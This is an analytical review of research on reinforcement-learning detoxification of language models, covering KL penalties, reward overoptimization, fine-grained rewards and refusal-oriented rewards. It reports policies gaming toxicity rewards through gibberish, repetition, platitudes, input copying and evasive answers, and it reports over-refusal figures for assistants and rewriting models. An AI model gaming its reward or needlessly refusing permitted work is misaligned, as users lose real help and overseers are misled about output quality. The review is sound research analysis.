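Policies trained with a KL penalty have mostly stayed fluent, while policies trained without one have written gibberish. This doesn't prove that the penalty was responsible, because the experiments also used different rewards, tasks and algorithms. A better test is to train the same model on the same toxicity reward and change only the penalty. Lu and colleagues did this with Quark on GPT-2 Large in 2022, and the penalty made little difference.

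### Removing the penalty from Quark

The table gives results on the validation prompts for Quark trained without a KL penalty, with the exact penalty, and with an approximation. The exact penalty sums over the whole vocabulary at each position. The approximation takes less compute because it uses only the token that comes next in the text.

| KL penalty | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Output perplexity | Dist-2 | Dist-3 |
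|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 0.031 | 13.29 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Approximate | 0.194 | 0.038 | 13.86 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Exact | 0.194 | 0.035 | 12.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The exact KL penalty lowered perplexity by 4% compared with Quark without a penalty, and left diversity unchanged. The base model had a perplexity of 11.31 on the test prompts. If its perplexity was about the same on the validation prompts, Quark without a penalty raised perplexity by two points, and the penalty prevented less than a third of that rise.

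The approximate penalty gave the highest perplexity of the three. Lu and colleagues suspect that the approximation is too noisy, but the formula they print suggests another explanation. For a token y from a text in the data pool, the approximate penalty adds this term to the objective:

−β log( p₀(y) / p_θ(y) ) = β log p_θ(y) − β log p₀(y)

Training can't change the base model's probability p₀(y), so β log p_θ(y) is the only part of the KL penalty that has any effect. The objective already contains the text's log-likelihood, log p_θ(y), so with β = 0.05 the penalty only raises the weight on that term from 1 to 1.05 and doesn't restrain the policy.

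If the code follows this formula, the first two rows of the table describe almost the same experiment, but their perplexities differ by 0.57. The exact penalty's advantage over no penalty is also 0.57, so that advantage could be chance variation between training runs. A separate test with several values of β gives better evidence that the penalty has an effect. Larger values lowered perplexity and slightly raised toxicity, as one would expect.

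None of this shows that PPO could do without a penalty. Quark imitates texts that the model has already written, whereas PPO maximizes reward, and Ziegler and colleagues used PPO to train the policy that wrote gibberish. Training PPO on toxicity without a penalty would have been more informative, but Lu and colleagues didn't do this.

### Training on the best texts alone

A different change to Quark did far more damage. Quark normally trains on all five quantiles of its data pool, each under its own reward token. Lu and colleagues tried training on only the best quantile and varied how the model generated new samples during exploration.

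| Training texts | How the model explores | Expected maximum toxicity | Output perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All quantiles | Policy with the best reward token | 0.194 | 12.72 |
| All quantiles | Policy with a random reward token | 0.286 | 12.40 |
| All quantiles | Base model | 0.291 | 12.53 |
| Best quantile | Policy with the best reward token | 0.115 | 21.92 |
| Best quantile | Policy without reward tokens | 0.263 | 14.19 |

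With the best reward token, training on the best quantile alone cut expected maximum toxicity from 0.194 to 0.115, but it raised perplexity from 12.72 to 21.92 and lowered dist-2 from 0.79 to 0.43. The description doesn't suggest that this run dropped the KL penalty, so the penalty was probably active and failed to prevent the loss of variety. Repetitive loops would have lowered perplexity, so the policy probably wrote much the same odd text many times.

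Repetition could explain about three quarters of this run's fall in toxicity probability, from 0.035 to 0.014. If the drop in dist-2 made the 25 samples per prompt equivalent to about 14 different texts, toxicity probability would have fallen to 0.019 without any single text becoming less toxic.

It isn't obvious why training on the other four quantiles helps, because users generate text only under the best token, and the objective for that token is the same in both runs. Lu and colleagues suspect that the policy trained only on the best quantile overfits to its texts. Quark samples new texts about every 500 training steps. When it trains on all quantiles, only a fifth of its training examples come from the best one. Training on the best quantile alone repeats those texts five times as often, assuming the same number of steps. The new samples then resemble the old ones, score well, and make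 the best quantile even narrower.

The texts in the lower quantiles probably also help because all the reward tokens share one set of model parameters. The policy still has to predict ordinary and toxic text under the other tokens, so it can't easily lose the ability to produce human-like text. This serves much the same purpose as a KL penalty.

The run without reward tokens is hard to reconcile with overfitting. That run also used only the best quantile for training, yet its perplexity was just 14.19 and its toxicity stayed high. Lu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

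Two further tests fit the overfitting explanation better. Using more quantiles reduced toxicity but made the language slightly worse. With nine quantiles instead of five, the best quantile contains the top 11% of texts instead of the top 20%, so the policy learns from a narrower selection. Exploring more often, with the same number of training steps, reduced toxicity and increased diversity. Perplexity first fell, perhaps because a larger pool reduces overfitting, and then rose as toxicity got very low.

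In Quark, the choice of training texts affected fluency and diversity much more than the KL penalty did. A researcher who saw only the final model might have credited the penalty with preserving both.

### PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters

In *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*, Hugging Face, which hosts open models and maintains software for training them, experimented with larger models. It applied PPO to two sizes of GPT-Neo and to GPT-J, all open models from 2021. The reward came from a hate-speech classifier. In the final test, each model wrote a 30-token continuation of each of 400 toxic Wikipedia comments.

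| Model | Mean toxicity before PPO | Mean toxicity after PPO | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 0.163 | 0.115 | 29% |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | 0.188 | 0.092 | 51% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 0.170 | 0.151 | 11% |

Scores varied a lot between texts, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3. The fall for GPT-J is smaller than its standard error of about 0.02, so it may be due to chance.

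Hugging Face found that the largest models were hard to train and collapsed easily if the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, was too high. PPO's use of the KL penalty helps explain how this can happen. At the start of training, the policy and the base model are identical, so the log ratio in the penalty is zero for every text. The first round of updates therefore follows the toxicity reward alone, however large β is. With a high learning rate, the policy may already be writing gibberish by its next round of samples. The penalty gives all of these samples a low reward, but PPO learns from differences between samples, and comparing one piece of gibberish with another provides little information about how to get back to normal English.

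A KL penalty thus can't make up for updates that are too large. The experiment doesn't show how well the penalty works with a suitable learning rate, because Hugging Face did not vary the penalty and published no measure of fluency or diversity. The software also froze some of the lower layers to save memory, which limited how far the policy could change regardless of the penalty. Hugging Face recommends that later work check the diversity of detoxified models.

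### Comparing text at equal toxicity

A more recent experiment does measure the text. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026, not the Liu and colleagues behind DExperts) trained the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model using PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.4. The paper is about choosing training samples. Its method trains for two rounds and estimates how the final policy's expected reward would have changed without each sample. It then discards the 10% of samples that held back the reward most, whether or not their text was toxic, and repeats the two rounds with the rest.

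Liu, Tang and colleagues compared the filtered policy with a baseline at equal toxicity. They measured toxicity with a different classifier from the one that supplied the reward, and they report median perplexity instead of the average. The table gives averages over three training runs, with standard errors.

| Measure | With filtering | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Median output perplexity | 43.4 ± 2.6 | 50.5 ± 5.3 |
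| Distinct-2 | 0.79 ± 0.01 | 0.72 ± 0.03 |
| Distinct-3 | 0.96 ± 0.00 | 0.92 ± 0.02 |
| Repeated four-word sequences within a text | 0.37% ± 0.13 | 0.46% ± 0.10 |

All four measures favour filtering, but the evidence on fluency is weak because the gap in perplexity is only 1.2 times its standard error. The gap in distinct-2 is more convincing, at about twice its standard error, but it comes from only three runs.

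The appendix doesn't define its "unperturbed" baseline, which is most likely ordinary PPO without filtering, since the paper elsewhere treats removing a sample as a perturbation. The comparison doesn't include GPT-Neo before PPO, so we can't tell whether PPO with a KL penalty preserved the model's fluency and diversity. We can tell only that one such policy wrote somewhat more varied text than another.

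With filtering, training reached the standard run's best toxicity score in less than a third of the time. The unfiltered policy had probably trained longer by the time the two were equally toxic, which could explain its lower diversity. Either way, both policies apparently had the same KL coefficient, so the coefficient alone does not determine how varied the text is.

The paper is also unclear about which model the penalty compared the policy with. The main text defines the penalty as the divergence from the policy that generated the latest samples. Like clipping, this limits only how much the policy changes in each round. The appendix refers to "the reference policy", which usually means the base model.

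In this experiment, both Liu, Tang and colleagues and Hugging Face used the classifier's raw logit for the harmless class as the reward, rather than r(y) = 1 − t(y). Hugging Face had tried other versions and found that training went most smoothly with the logit. Suppose the classifier's confidence that a text is harmless rises from 99% to 99.9%. On the scale from 0 to 1, the reward rises by 0.009, and with a β of 0.05 the best policy makes the text 1.2 times as probable as before. The logit rises by about 2.3 if the logit for the other class stays the same, and with a β of 0.4 the text becomes about 320 times as probable. The logit reward therefore allows a much stronger push toward text that the classifier finds completely harmless, even though its β is eight times as large.

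### When a penalty does no more than stopping early

Toxicity experiments rarely vary the KL penalty, but researchers have studied it more closely with rewards based on human preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores, called gold scores, as the truth. They used this model to label the better answer in each pair, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimized GPT-3 models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the smaller reward models.

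The gold score first rose and then fell, although the score from the smaller reward model kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d (a − b log d), where d = √KL(policy ‖ initial model)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. If a is 1 and b is 0.4, the gold score is 1.52 at a KL divergence of 5, peaks at about 1.79 near a divergence of 20, and falls to 0.79 at 100.

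Gao and colleagues trained most of their policies without a KL penalty. When they varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, not on the penalty's strength. In the example, a penalty that makes the policy settle at a divergence of 20 gives a gold score of 1.79. Stopping a run without a penalty at a divergence of 20 gives the same score. In both cases someone has to find the right point by checking quality, because a penalty that holds the policy at 5 or lets it drift to 100 gives a worse result.

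At the same divergence, penalized policies also got higher scores from the smaller reward model than unpenalized ones, but no better gold scores. One likely reason is that the penalty discourages changes that don't raise the reward, so more of the divergence comes from changes that do. If the same happens with toxicity, a penalized policy will get a lower toxicity score from its classifier than an unpenalized one at the same divergence, without writing better text.

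These policies did well without a KL penalty, but the one Ziegler and colleagues trained on sentiment without a penalty wrote gibberish. The reward is probably the main difference. Training a reward model on choices between whole answers should lower its scores for gibberish somewhat, while training a classifier on sentiment or toxicity should barely lower them. A policy therefore has more need of a penalty or early stopping when its reward depends less on good language.

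The experiment also provides only limited evidence about fluency. The gold score measures overall preference, so it could decline because of false statements or excessive length as well as bad grammar, and it does not measure diversity across samples. Gao and colleagues warn that the result about the penalty may depend heavily on the training settings. PPO's own limits on how much the policy can change per round were also active in every run. However, the larger policy's gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller one's, which suggests that Hugging Face's larger models collapsed because of how they were trained and not simply because of their size.

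Their results also make KL divergence a poor measure of damage across different methods. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest reward. The KL divergence is then

log n − (n − 1)/n

which comes to only 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence for the same improvement. A policy can move a long way in directions that affect neither the reward nor the quality of the text, or it can change its behaviour considerably with a small, well-aimed shift. Even if Lu and colleagues had reported the KL divergence of their Quark and PPO policies, the figures wouldn't have shown which one had lost more fluency.

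*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as DPO. DPO's objective includes the trade-off between reward and KL divergence, yet quality still declined when the policy moved too far from the reference model. GPT-4 judged quality, and correcting for its possible preference for long answers didn't remove the decline. For toxicity, Yidou-Weng and colleagues list a dist-2 of 0.76 for DPO, so a penalty built into the objective doesn't guarantee varied text either.

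### When a small divergence is no protection

Relying on a KL penalty means assuming that a policy close to the base model can't exploit the reward very much. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this assumption fails for some rewards. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true quality of a text and X is the error in its score. Whether the assumption fails depends on how often the base model writes texts whose scores have extreme errors. It can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

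Suppose a policy behaves like the base model except that, with probability 1/t, it writes a text that scores above t. This raises its average reward by at least about 1, because about one sample in t earns a reward above t. The table gives the KL divergence this requires when the base model's probability of scoring above t is 1/t³ (a heavy tail) or e⁻ᵗ (not a heavy tail).

| Threshold t | Policy's probability of scoring above t | KL with heavy tail | KL with light tail |
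|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 1.00 |

A given gain in average reward always requires about the same KL divergence when the reward has a light tail, but with a heavy tail the divergence required falls toward zero as the texts become more extreme. For example, a policy could write ordinary text 9,999 times out of 10,000 and an absurd text with an enormous score once. Its average reward would be much higher and its KL divergence tiny, but its writing would be no better than before. Kwa and colleagues show that such policies exist, but not that training will produce them, and they think it more likely that reward and divergence would grow together.

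This failure can't happen with r(y) = 1 − t(y), because no text can have a reward above 1. If the base model's average reward is 0.90, writing a text with reward 1 in 1% of cases adds only 0.001 to the average. A raw logit has no ceiling, so its tail would need checking. Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found their scores consistent with light tails. For the larger one, they also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A model that wrote the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have raised its average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13.

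If errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, the penalty works as intended, and quality keeps rising as the penalty weakens, provided there is no upper limit on how good a text can be. The second condition can fail even when errors average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality has a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is exactly right for very good and very bad texts, but for texts with a quality between −1 and 1 it has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. About three texts in ten million score above 5 because they are excellent, while about five in a thousand are mediocre and score above 5 because of a lucky error. Selecting for very high scores therefore gives mediocre text almost every time. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a link between errors and quality also caused the decline that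 Gao and colleagues measured.

For a toxicity score, the link is much more direct. If V is the overall quality of a text, then word salad and platitudes have large positive errors because their quality is poor and their reward is high. The theorem that supports the penalty doesn't cover this case.

### How much divergence the data can support

The right amount of KL divergence also depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy should move if its reward model learned from M comparisons between pairs of answers. In their simplified model, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a share p of all possible answers relevant. With a KL divergence of at most K, no policy can improve the average true reward by more than

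σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Suppose p is 1% and there are 300,000 comparisons. The logarithm is then 8.7, so allowing a divergence above 8.7 doesn't raise the limit and only risks exploiting errors in the reward model. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the logarithm to just 11.0.

Aouad and colleagues tested the pattern with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on up to 300,000 of its choices. A formula of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. They used best-of-n sampling and directly reweighted the base model's answers, so PPO training problems, such as too high a learning rate, could not affect the outcome.

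This theory gives people who train on preferences a principled reason to limit divergence from the base model, and a rough idea of how the limit should grow with the amount of data. It is less useful for detoxification, because its comparisons record which answer is better overall. A classifier trained on ten times as many toxicity labels may justify moving further from the base model to remove toxic text. But those labels contain almost no information about grammar or relevance, so they can't show how far the policy can move before its language gets worse.

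## Do richer rewards prevent evasive answers?

Researchers have tried to make the toxicity reward more informative in two ways. Some locate the toxicity more precisely, so that training penalizes only the insulting sentence or word. Others add a reward term for qualities the text should keep, such as its meaning or usefulness. Precise penalties may spare harmless words, but they don't discourage empty replies, which contain nothing to penalize. The added term therefore seems more likely to prevent evasion.

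### Paying for each sentence

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained GPT-2 Large with PPO on two versions of a Perspective reward. One version scores the finished text and pays 1 − t(y) at the last token. The other queries Perspective after every sentence and pays for the change in the toxicity score:

reward for sentence j = t(y₁ … yⱼ₋₁) − t(y₁ … yⱼ)

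Here are three sentences about the argument at dinner, with invented scores. The text starts with a toxicity score of 0.

| Sentence | Toxicity score of the text so far | Reward for the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Neither of us would pass the salt. | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| He is a complete idiot about taxes. | 0.70 | −0.65 |
| Our mother changed the subject. | 0.55 | +0.15 |

The whole-text reward of 0.45 doesn't show which sentence caused the problem. PPO's value function has to learn this from many examples. Until it does, training may also make the sentence about the salt less probable because it appeared next to an insult. The sentence-level reward directly identifies the second sentence as the problem.

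The three sentence rewards add up to −0.55, which is the whole-text reward minus 1. The intermediate scores always cancel, so the two totals differ by the same constant for every text. Both versions therefore have the same best policy if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Three platitudes with a final toxicity score of 0.01 still get a higher reward than a frank account with a score of 0.05. Padding also raises the total reward under both versions, since the third sentence adds 0.15 only by diluting the insult.

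Wu and colleagues generated four continuations of up to 48 tokens for each prompt, took the highest toxicity score of the four, and averaged these scores across prompts. Their results are not comparable with those that use the highest score of 25 continuations.

| Method | Highest toxicity among 4 | Output perplexity | Dist-2 | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.192 | 9.58 | 0.947 | 0.931 |
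| PPO, whole-text reward | 0.130 | 11.75 | 0.943 | 0.926 |
| PPO, sentence-level reward | 0.081 | 9.77 | 0.949 | 0.932 |

The sentence-level reward cut toxicity by 58% and raised perplexity by 2%, while the whole-text reward cut toxicity by 32% and raised perplexity by 23%. Diversity barely changed with either reward. Since the two rewards favour the same texts in the long run, the difference probably comes from how efficiently PPO learned from them. If so, some of the fluency lost under the whole-text reward was due to a training problem rather than an unavoidable result of optimizing against a toxicity score. None of these measures detects bland text.

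### Rewarding each token

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, went further and scored every token. Their method, TOLE, uses the reward

r = σ( P(non-toxic | text including the token) − P(non-toxic | text before it) )

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If "idiot" lowers the classifier's probability from 0.95 to 0.30, it earns σ(−0.65), or 0.34. A word that changes nothing earns 0.50, even in a text that is already very toxic or perfectly harmless.

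A policy can also learn the classifier's quirks from such detailed feedback. To make this harder, TOLE sorts the rewards into intervals and adds random noise within each interval, which preserves only their rough order. In a sentiment experiment, training on the raw scores reduced diversity and control over sentiment.

The next table gives the results for GPT-2 Large on non-toxic prompts, with 25 continuations each.

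| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Output perplexity | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.31 | 0.85 |
| PPO | 0.288 | 0.130 | 18.22 | 0.82 |
| Quark | 0.237 | 0.118 | 17.23 | 0.81 |
| TOLE | 0.206 | 0.105 | 15.45 | 0.80 |

Of the three trained policies, TOLE has the lowest toxicity and perplexity, but also the lowest diversity. Its advantage is doubtful, because PPO and Quark did much better in Lu and colleagues' own experiments, where Quark's figures were better than TOLE's on all four measures. Some of the gap may arise because Lu and colleagues trained on Perspective's scores, while Li, Wei and colleagues trained a classifier on public comments.

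Token-level and whole-text rewards were compared directly, with the rest of the method unchanged, but tested only on sentiment. The whole-text version learned much more slowly than the token-level one. Li, Wei and colleagues also worry that a policy will find shortcuts when the scorer is too simple, and suggest adding more requirements to the reward.

### A classifier that also recognizes identity groups

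Locating toxicity precisely doesn't help if the classifier scores the word "gay" as an insult. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, tried to correct this error in the reward model. They trained a BERT model on six tasks that share most of its parameters: detecting toxicity, identifying its type, and recognizing mentions of gender, religion, race or ethnicity, and sexual orientation. Learning to recognize mentions of a group is meant to make the model less likely to treat the group's name as a sign of abuse. Only the toxicity output supplies the reward.

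The new classifier found 90% of the toxic comments, compared with 71% for a BERT model trained on toxicity alone. Of the comments it flagged, 89% were toxic, compared with 83% for the BERT model. These are overall figures, so they don't show whether it made fewer errors on harmless comments about minorities.

Faal and colleagues then used PPO with a KL penalty to train the smallest GPT-2 and tested it on BOLD prompts about different groups. They based toxicity probability on 20 continuations per prompt instead of 25.

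| Subject of the prompts | Toxicity probability, before and after | Output perplexity, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.525 / 0.022 | 71.18 / 77.69 |
| Men | 0.434 / 0.020 | 73.49 / 76.22 |
| European Americans | 0.374 / 0.018 | 83.58 / 83.28 |
| African Americans | 0.447 / 0.018 | 83.44 / 78.23 |
| Asian Americans | 0.375 / 0.034 | 81.39 / 78.72 |
| Latino Americans | 0.430 / 0.020 | 81.12 / 74.17 |
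| Religion | 0.453 / 0.020 | 71.18 / 95.06 |

Toxicity fell sharply for every group, and perplexity rose substantially only for religion, by 34%. But the toxicity scores came from Perspective, which is biased against some identity words, so a policy that stopped writing about the groups would also get low scores. Faal and colleagues also didn't train a policy on the simpler classifier, so we can't tell whether recognizing identity groups changed the text.

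They did run the PPO test that Lu and colleagues left out, removing the KL penalty while keeping the toxicity reward. The paper prints five continuations from this policy. Most begin with a few ordinary words and then repeat a word fragment or short phrase to the end. Five samples can't show how often this happened, but the policy evidently still needed the penalty, even with the improved classifier.

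### What happens when one reward is missing

Wu and colleagues also tested the effect of removing one quality from a reward that covered several. They trained T5-large, an open Google model, to answer questions using passages supplied with each one. Three learned reward models scored the answers for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. The relevance model also penalized repetition and incoherence.

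In the table, relevance and accuracy are the shares of text segments in which the corresponding reward model detected no error. Completeness is an unbounded score.

| Rewards used in training | Relevance | Accuracy | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without accuracy | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
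| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the passages, so its answers looked very complete but addressed the question poorly. Removing the accuracy reward instead led to brief, direct answers in which many of the facts were invented.

A relevance reward can also favour short, incomplete answers. When Wu and colleagues doubled its weight from 0.2 to 0.4, the average length fell from 110 to 75 and the answers became less accurate and less complete. Adding a relevance score to a toxicity score might therefore stop a policy from writing about tomatoes after a prompt about politics, but a short, safe remark about politics could still score highest.

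### Keeping the meaning of a source text

Measuring what a text should keep is easier in rewriting, where the program receives a toxic sentence and has to express its meaning politely. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion to do this. For a source sentence s and a rewrite o, the reward is

R(s, o) = λ · NonToxic(o) + Sim(s, o)

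NonToxic is a BERT classifier's probability that the rewrite is harmless. Sim is how similar the two sentences are in meaning. A second model estimates this by turning each sentence into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. The final models use λ = 5.

Training begins with ordinary fine-tuning on about 2,000 pairs of toxic sentences and human rewrites. It continues with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a variant of PPO that needs no value function. GRPO compares several outputs for the same input:

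1. The policy writes a group of rewrites of one sentence, here four.
2. The program calculates the reward of each rewrite.
3. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage of every token in that rewrite.
4. It uses these advantages to update the policy as in PPO, with clipping and a KL penalty.

Suppose the source is "this idiot raised our taxes again", and the four outputs receive these invented scores:

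| Output | NonToxic | Sim | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| this man raised our taxes again | 0.98 | 0.85 | 5.75 | 0.74 |
| taxes have gone up again | 0.99 | 0.65 | 5.60 | 0.66 |
| I can't help with that | 0.99 | 0.05 | 5.00 | 0.31 |
| this idiot raised our taxes again | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.50 | −1.71 |

The refusal has a lower reward than either proper rewrite, but GRPO still makes it more probable because the unchanged insult lowers the average reward. If a second good rewrite with a reward of 5.70 replaces the insult, the refusal's advantage drops to −1.70. The similarity term therefore discourages refusals much more strongly once the policy usually writes harmless text.

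Llama refused to rewrite 278 of the 671 test sentences before training, and 99 after GRPO without the initial fine-tuning stage. Refusals fell by almost two thirds, but about one in seven sentences still got no rewrite, which may be one reason why the fine-tuning mattered.

The test used a separate classifier for toxicity and another model for grammar. The similarity and grammar figures in the row for GRPO alone exclude refusals.

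| Source of the rewrites | Non-toxic | Similarity to the source | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 95.5% | 77.3 | 88.2% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on all pairs | 86.1% | 83.1 | 93.1% |
| Llama, GRPO alone | 78.1% | 70.2 | 96.9% |
| Llama, fine-tuning and GRPO | 96.0% | 82.4 | 88.4% |
| Qwen, fine-tuned on all pairs | 90.3% | 83.1 | 90.2% |
| Qwen, fine-tuning and GRPO | 93.7% | 83.9 | 87.3% |

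Fine-tuning followed by GRPO made both models' rewrites less toxic than fine-tuning on all pairs did, with almost the same similarity to the source. On two datasets not used in training, Llama's rewrites improved on both toxicity and similarity. The share of grammatical sentences fell on the main test, which is unsurprising because the reward has no term for grammar. Yu and colleagues didn't train a policy without the similarity term, so the experiment can't show how much that term contributed.

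A policy can exploit the similarity term by copying its input. Copying an open insult is a bad strategy when non-toxicity has a weight of λ = 5, but the classifier can miss a veiled insult. Suppose "people like you always find someone else to pay" scores 0.95 for non-toxicity. An exact copy then earns 5.75, while a kinder rewrite that scores 0.99 for non-toxicity and 0.70 for similarity earns only 5.65. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their models handle implicit toxicity poorly. When they raised λ from 5 to 7, the rewrites did not become less toxic, possibly because the reward classifier was missing toxicity that the test classifier detected.

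The models also score higher on similarity than the human annotators, but this doesn't prove that their rewrites are better. A person may need to change many words to remove an insult properly, while a method that changes only one swear word will get a high score.

Rewarding similarity to a source text is hard to apply to open-ended continuation, because a prompt doesn't determine what the continuation should mean. The prompt "My brother and I argued about the election at dinner, and" has many good continuations with different meanings. Rewarding similarity to the prompt would encourage the policy to repeat it, and rewarding similarity to one human-written continuation would penalize the other good ones.

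### Rules about when and how to refuse

An assistant has no source text to preserve either, but its reply can usually be judged against a request. Anthropic's early assistants learned to evade difficult questions because they were trained on people's preferences about harmlessness. Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid this problem in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) by stating in detail which requests an assistant should refuse and what a good refusal looks like.

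Their reward for a reply c to a prompt p is

R(p, c) = R_helpful(p, c) + Σ wᵢ φᵢ(p, c)

R_helpful comes from a reward model trained only on people's judgements of helpfulness. Most φ terms are a language model grader's estimate of the probability that a simple statement about the reply is true, such as that it refuses, criticizes the user, or gives a complete and accurate answer. One statement describes a "nonsensical response which does not logically follow the conversation", with a sudden question about pizza as the example, so topic avoidance this obvious counts as a fault.

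The weights w depend on the desired type of reply, so the same refusal can earn a high reward after a request for a weapon and a low one after a request for a recipe. To set the weights, the program compares better and worse replies to the same prompt and minimizes

max( 0, 1 + R(worse reply) − R(better reply) )

This loss is zero when the better reply's reward is at least one point higher. Suppose a refusal should rank above an irrelevant remark about pizza, and that remark should rank above instructions for a robbery. If their rewards are 2.5, −0.3 and −1.0, the first gap is 2.8, which gives no loss, and the second is 0.7, which gives a loss of 0.3.

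Mu and colleagues compared this reward with ordinary human safety data, using models similar in size to GPT-4. For the first two columns, members of the research team judged replies without knowing which model wrote them. The last column comes from automatic grading of replies to 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations.

| Training | Acceptable requests not refused | Free of disallowed content | Free of disallowed content, unsafe prompts |
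|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 98.1% | 93.6% | 69.3% |
| Helpfulness and human safety data | 84.7% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Helpfulness and rules | 97.0% | 97.3% | 96.0% |

Using the rules instead of human safety data reduced needless refusals from 15.3% to 3.0%, but it raised the share of replies to the unsafe prompts that contained disallowed content from 0.2% to 4.0%. Mu and colleagues prefer the rules because they score better on a measure that weights safety and the avoidance of needless refusals equally. A developer who considers one dangerous reply worse than many needless refusals could reasonably choose the human data.

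Further tests on a smaller model support keeping a helpfulness term. Using only the rules as the reward for safety-related prompts slightly increased needless refusals. Needless refusals also became rarer as the grader improved. The smallest grader judged only 44% of the statements correctly, compared with 94% for the largest, and with small graders the policy mainly learned to refuse.

Rules can also produce uniform text. For requests that the assistant should refuse outright, they favour a brief apology and a statement that it can't help, so a single stock sentence may earn nearly the highest possible reward every time. This distribution collapse is deliberate and does little harm when the request is for a weapon, but it becomes a problem if the grader or the policy misjudges which requests to refuse outright.

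### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI's later method gives the assistant an alternative to answering fully or refusing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the reward, which OpenAI also used to train GPT-5:

r = h · s

The safety score s is 1 for a reply that follows OpenAI's content policy, 0 for one that seriously violates it, and in between for one with minor violations. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. A reply can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives. Both scores take the prompt into account.

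The policy allows a general overview of how car thieves work, but not detailed instructions. The table applies the formula to invented scores for four replies to a question about car theft.

| Reply | Toxicity reward | h | s | h · s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions for stealing a car | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| I can't help with that | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Security matters to all of us | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
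| An overview of common methods, with advice for owners | 0.97 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |

The toxicity reward gives these replies nearly equal scores and ranks the most useful safe one last. Under the new reward, the platitude and the bare refusal score barely higher than the dangerous instructions, so training strongly favors replies that are both safe and useful.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, and varied only the safety training. They also compared GPT-5 Thinking with the older o3, although the two differ in many other ways. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared replies to 2,000 prompts from ChatGPT users about illicit behaviour.

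| Model | Replies judged safe | Judged the more helpful of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3, refusal training | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, safe completions | 90% | 56% |

The controlled pair provides good evidence that the new training made replies more helpful without making them less safe overall. Results from an automatic grader on about 9,000 prompts were similar. The grader scored helpfulness from 1 to 4, and only for safe replies. The largest gain, more than one point, was on prompts with malicious intent. A bare refusal or an off-topic reply scores 1, and general safety advice that doesn't help with the task scores 2, so some of that gain may come from refusals with better explanations. The controlled model improved only slightly on harmless requests, where evasion is least justified.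 It also became slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, although Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe.

OpenAI designed these tests for its own models. Pattison and colleagues independently tested refusals in spring 2026 and included the later GPT-5.4, but they didn't compare training methods, so their results can't show whether safe completions made needless refusals less common. *ALTSTEER* (2026) has a narrower aim. It steers a model as it writes, trying to make refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing which requests the model refuses. Such a method could improve the refusals without making needless ones less common.

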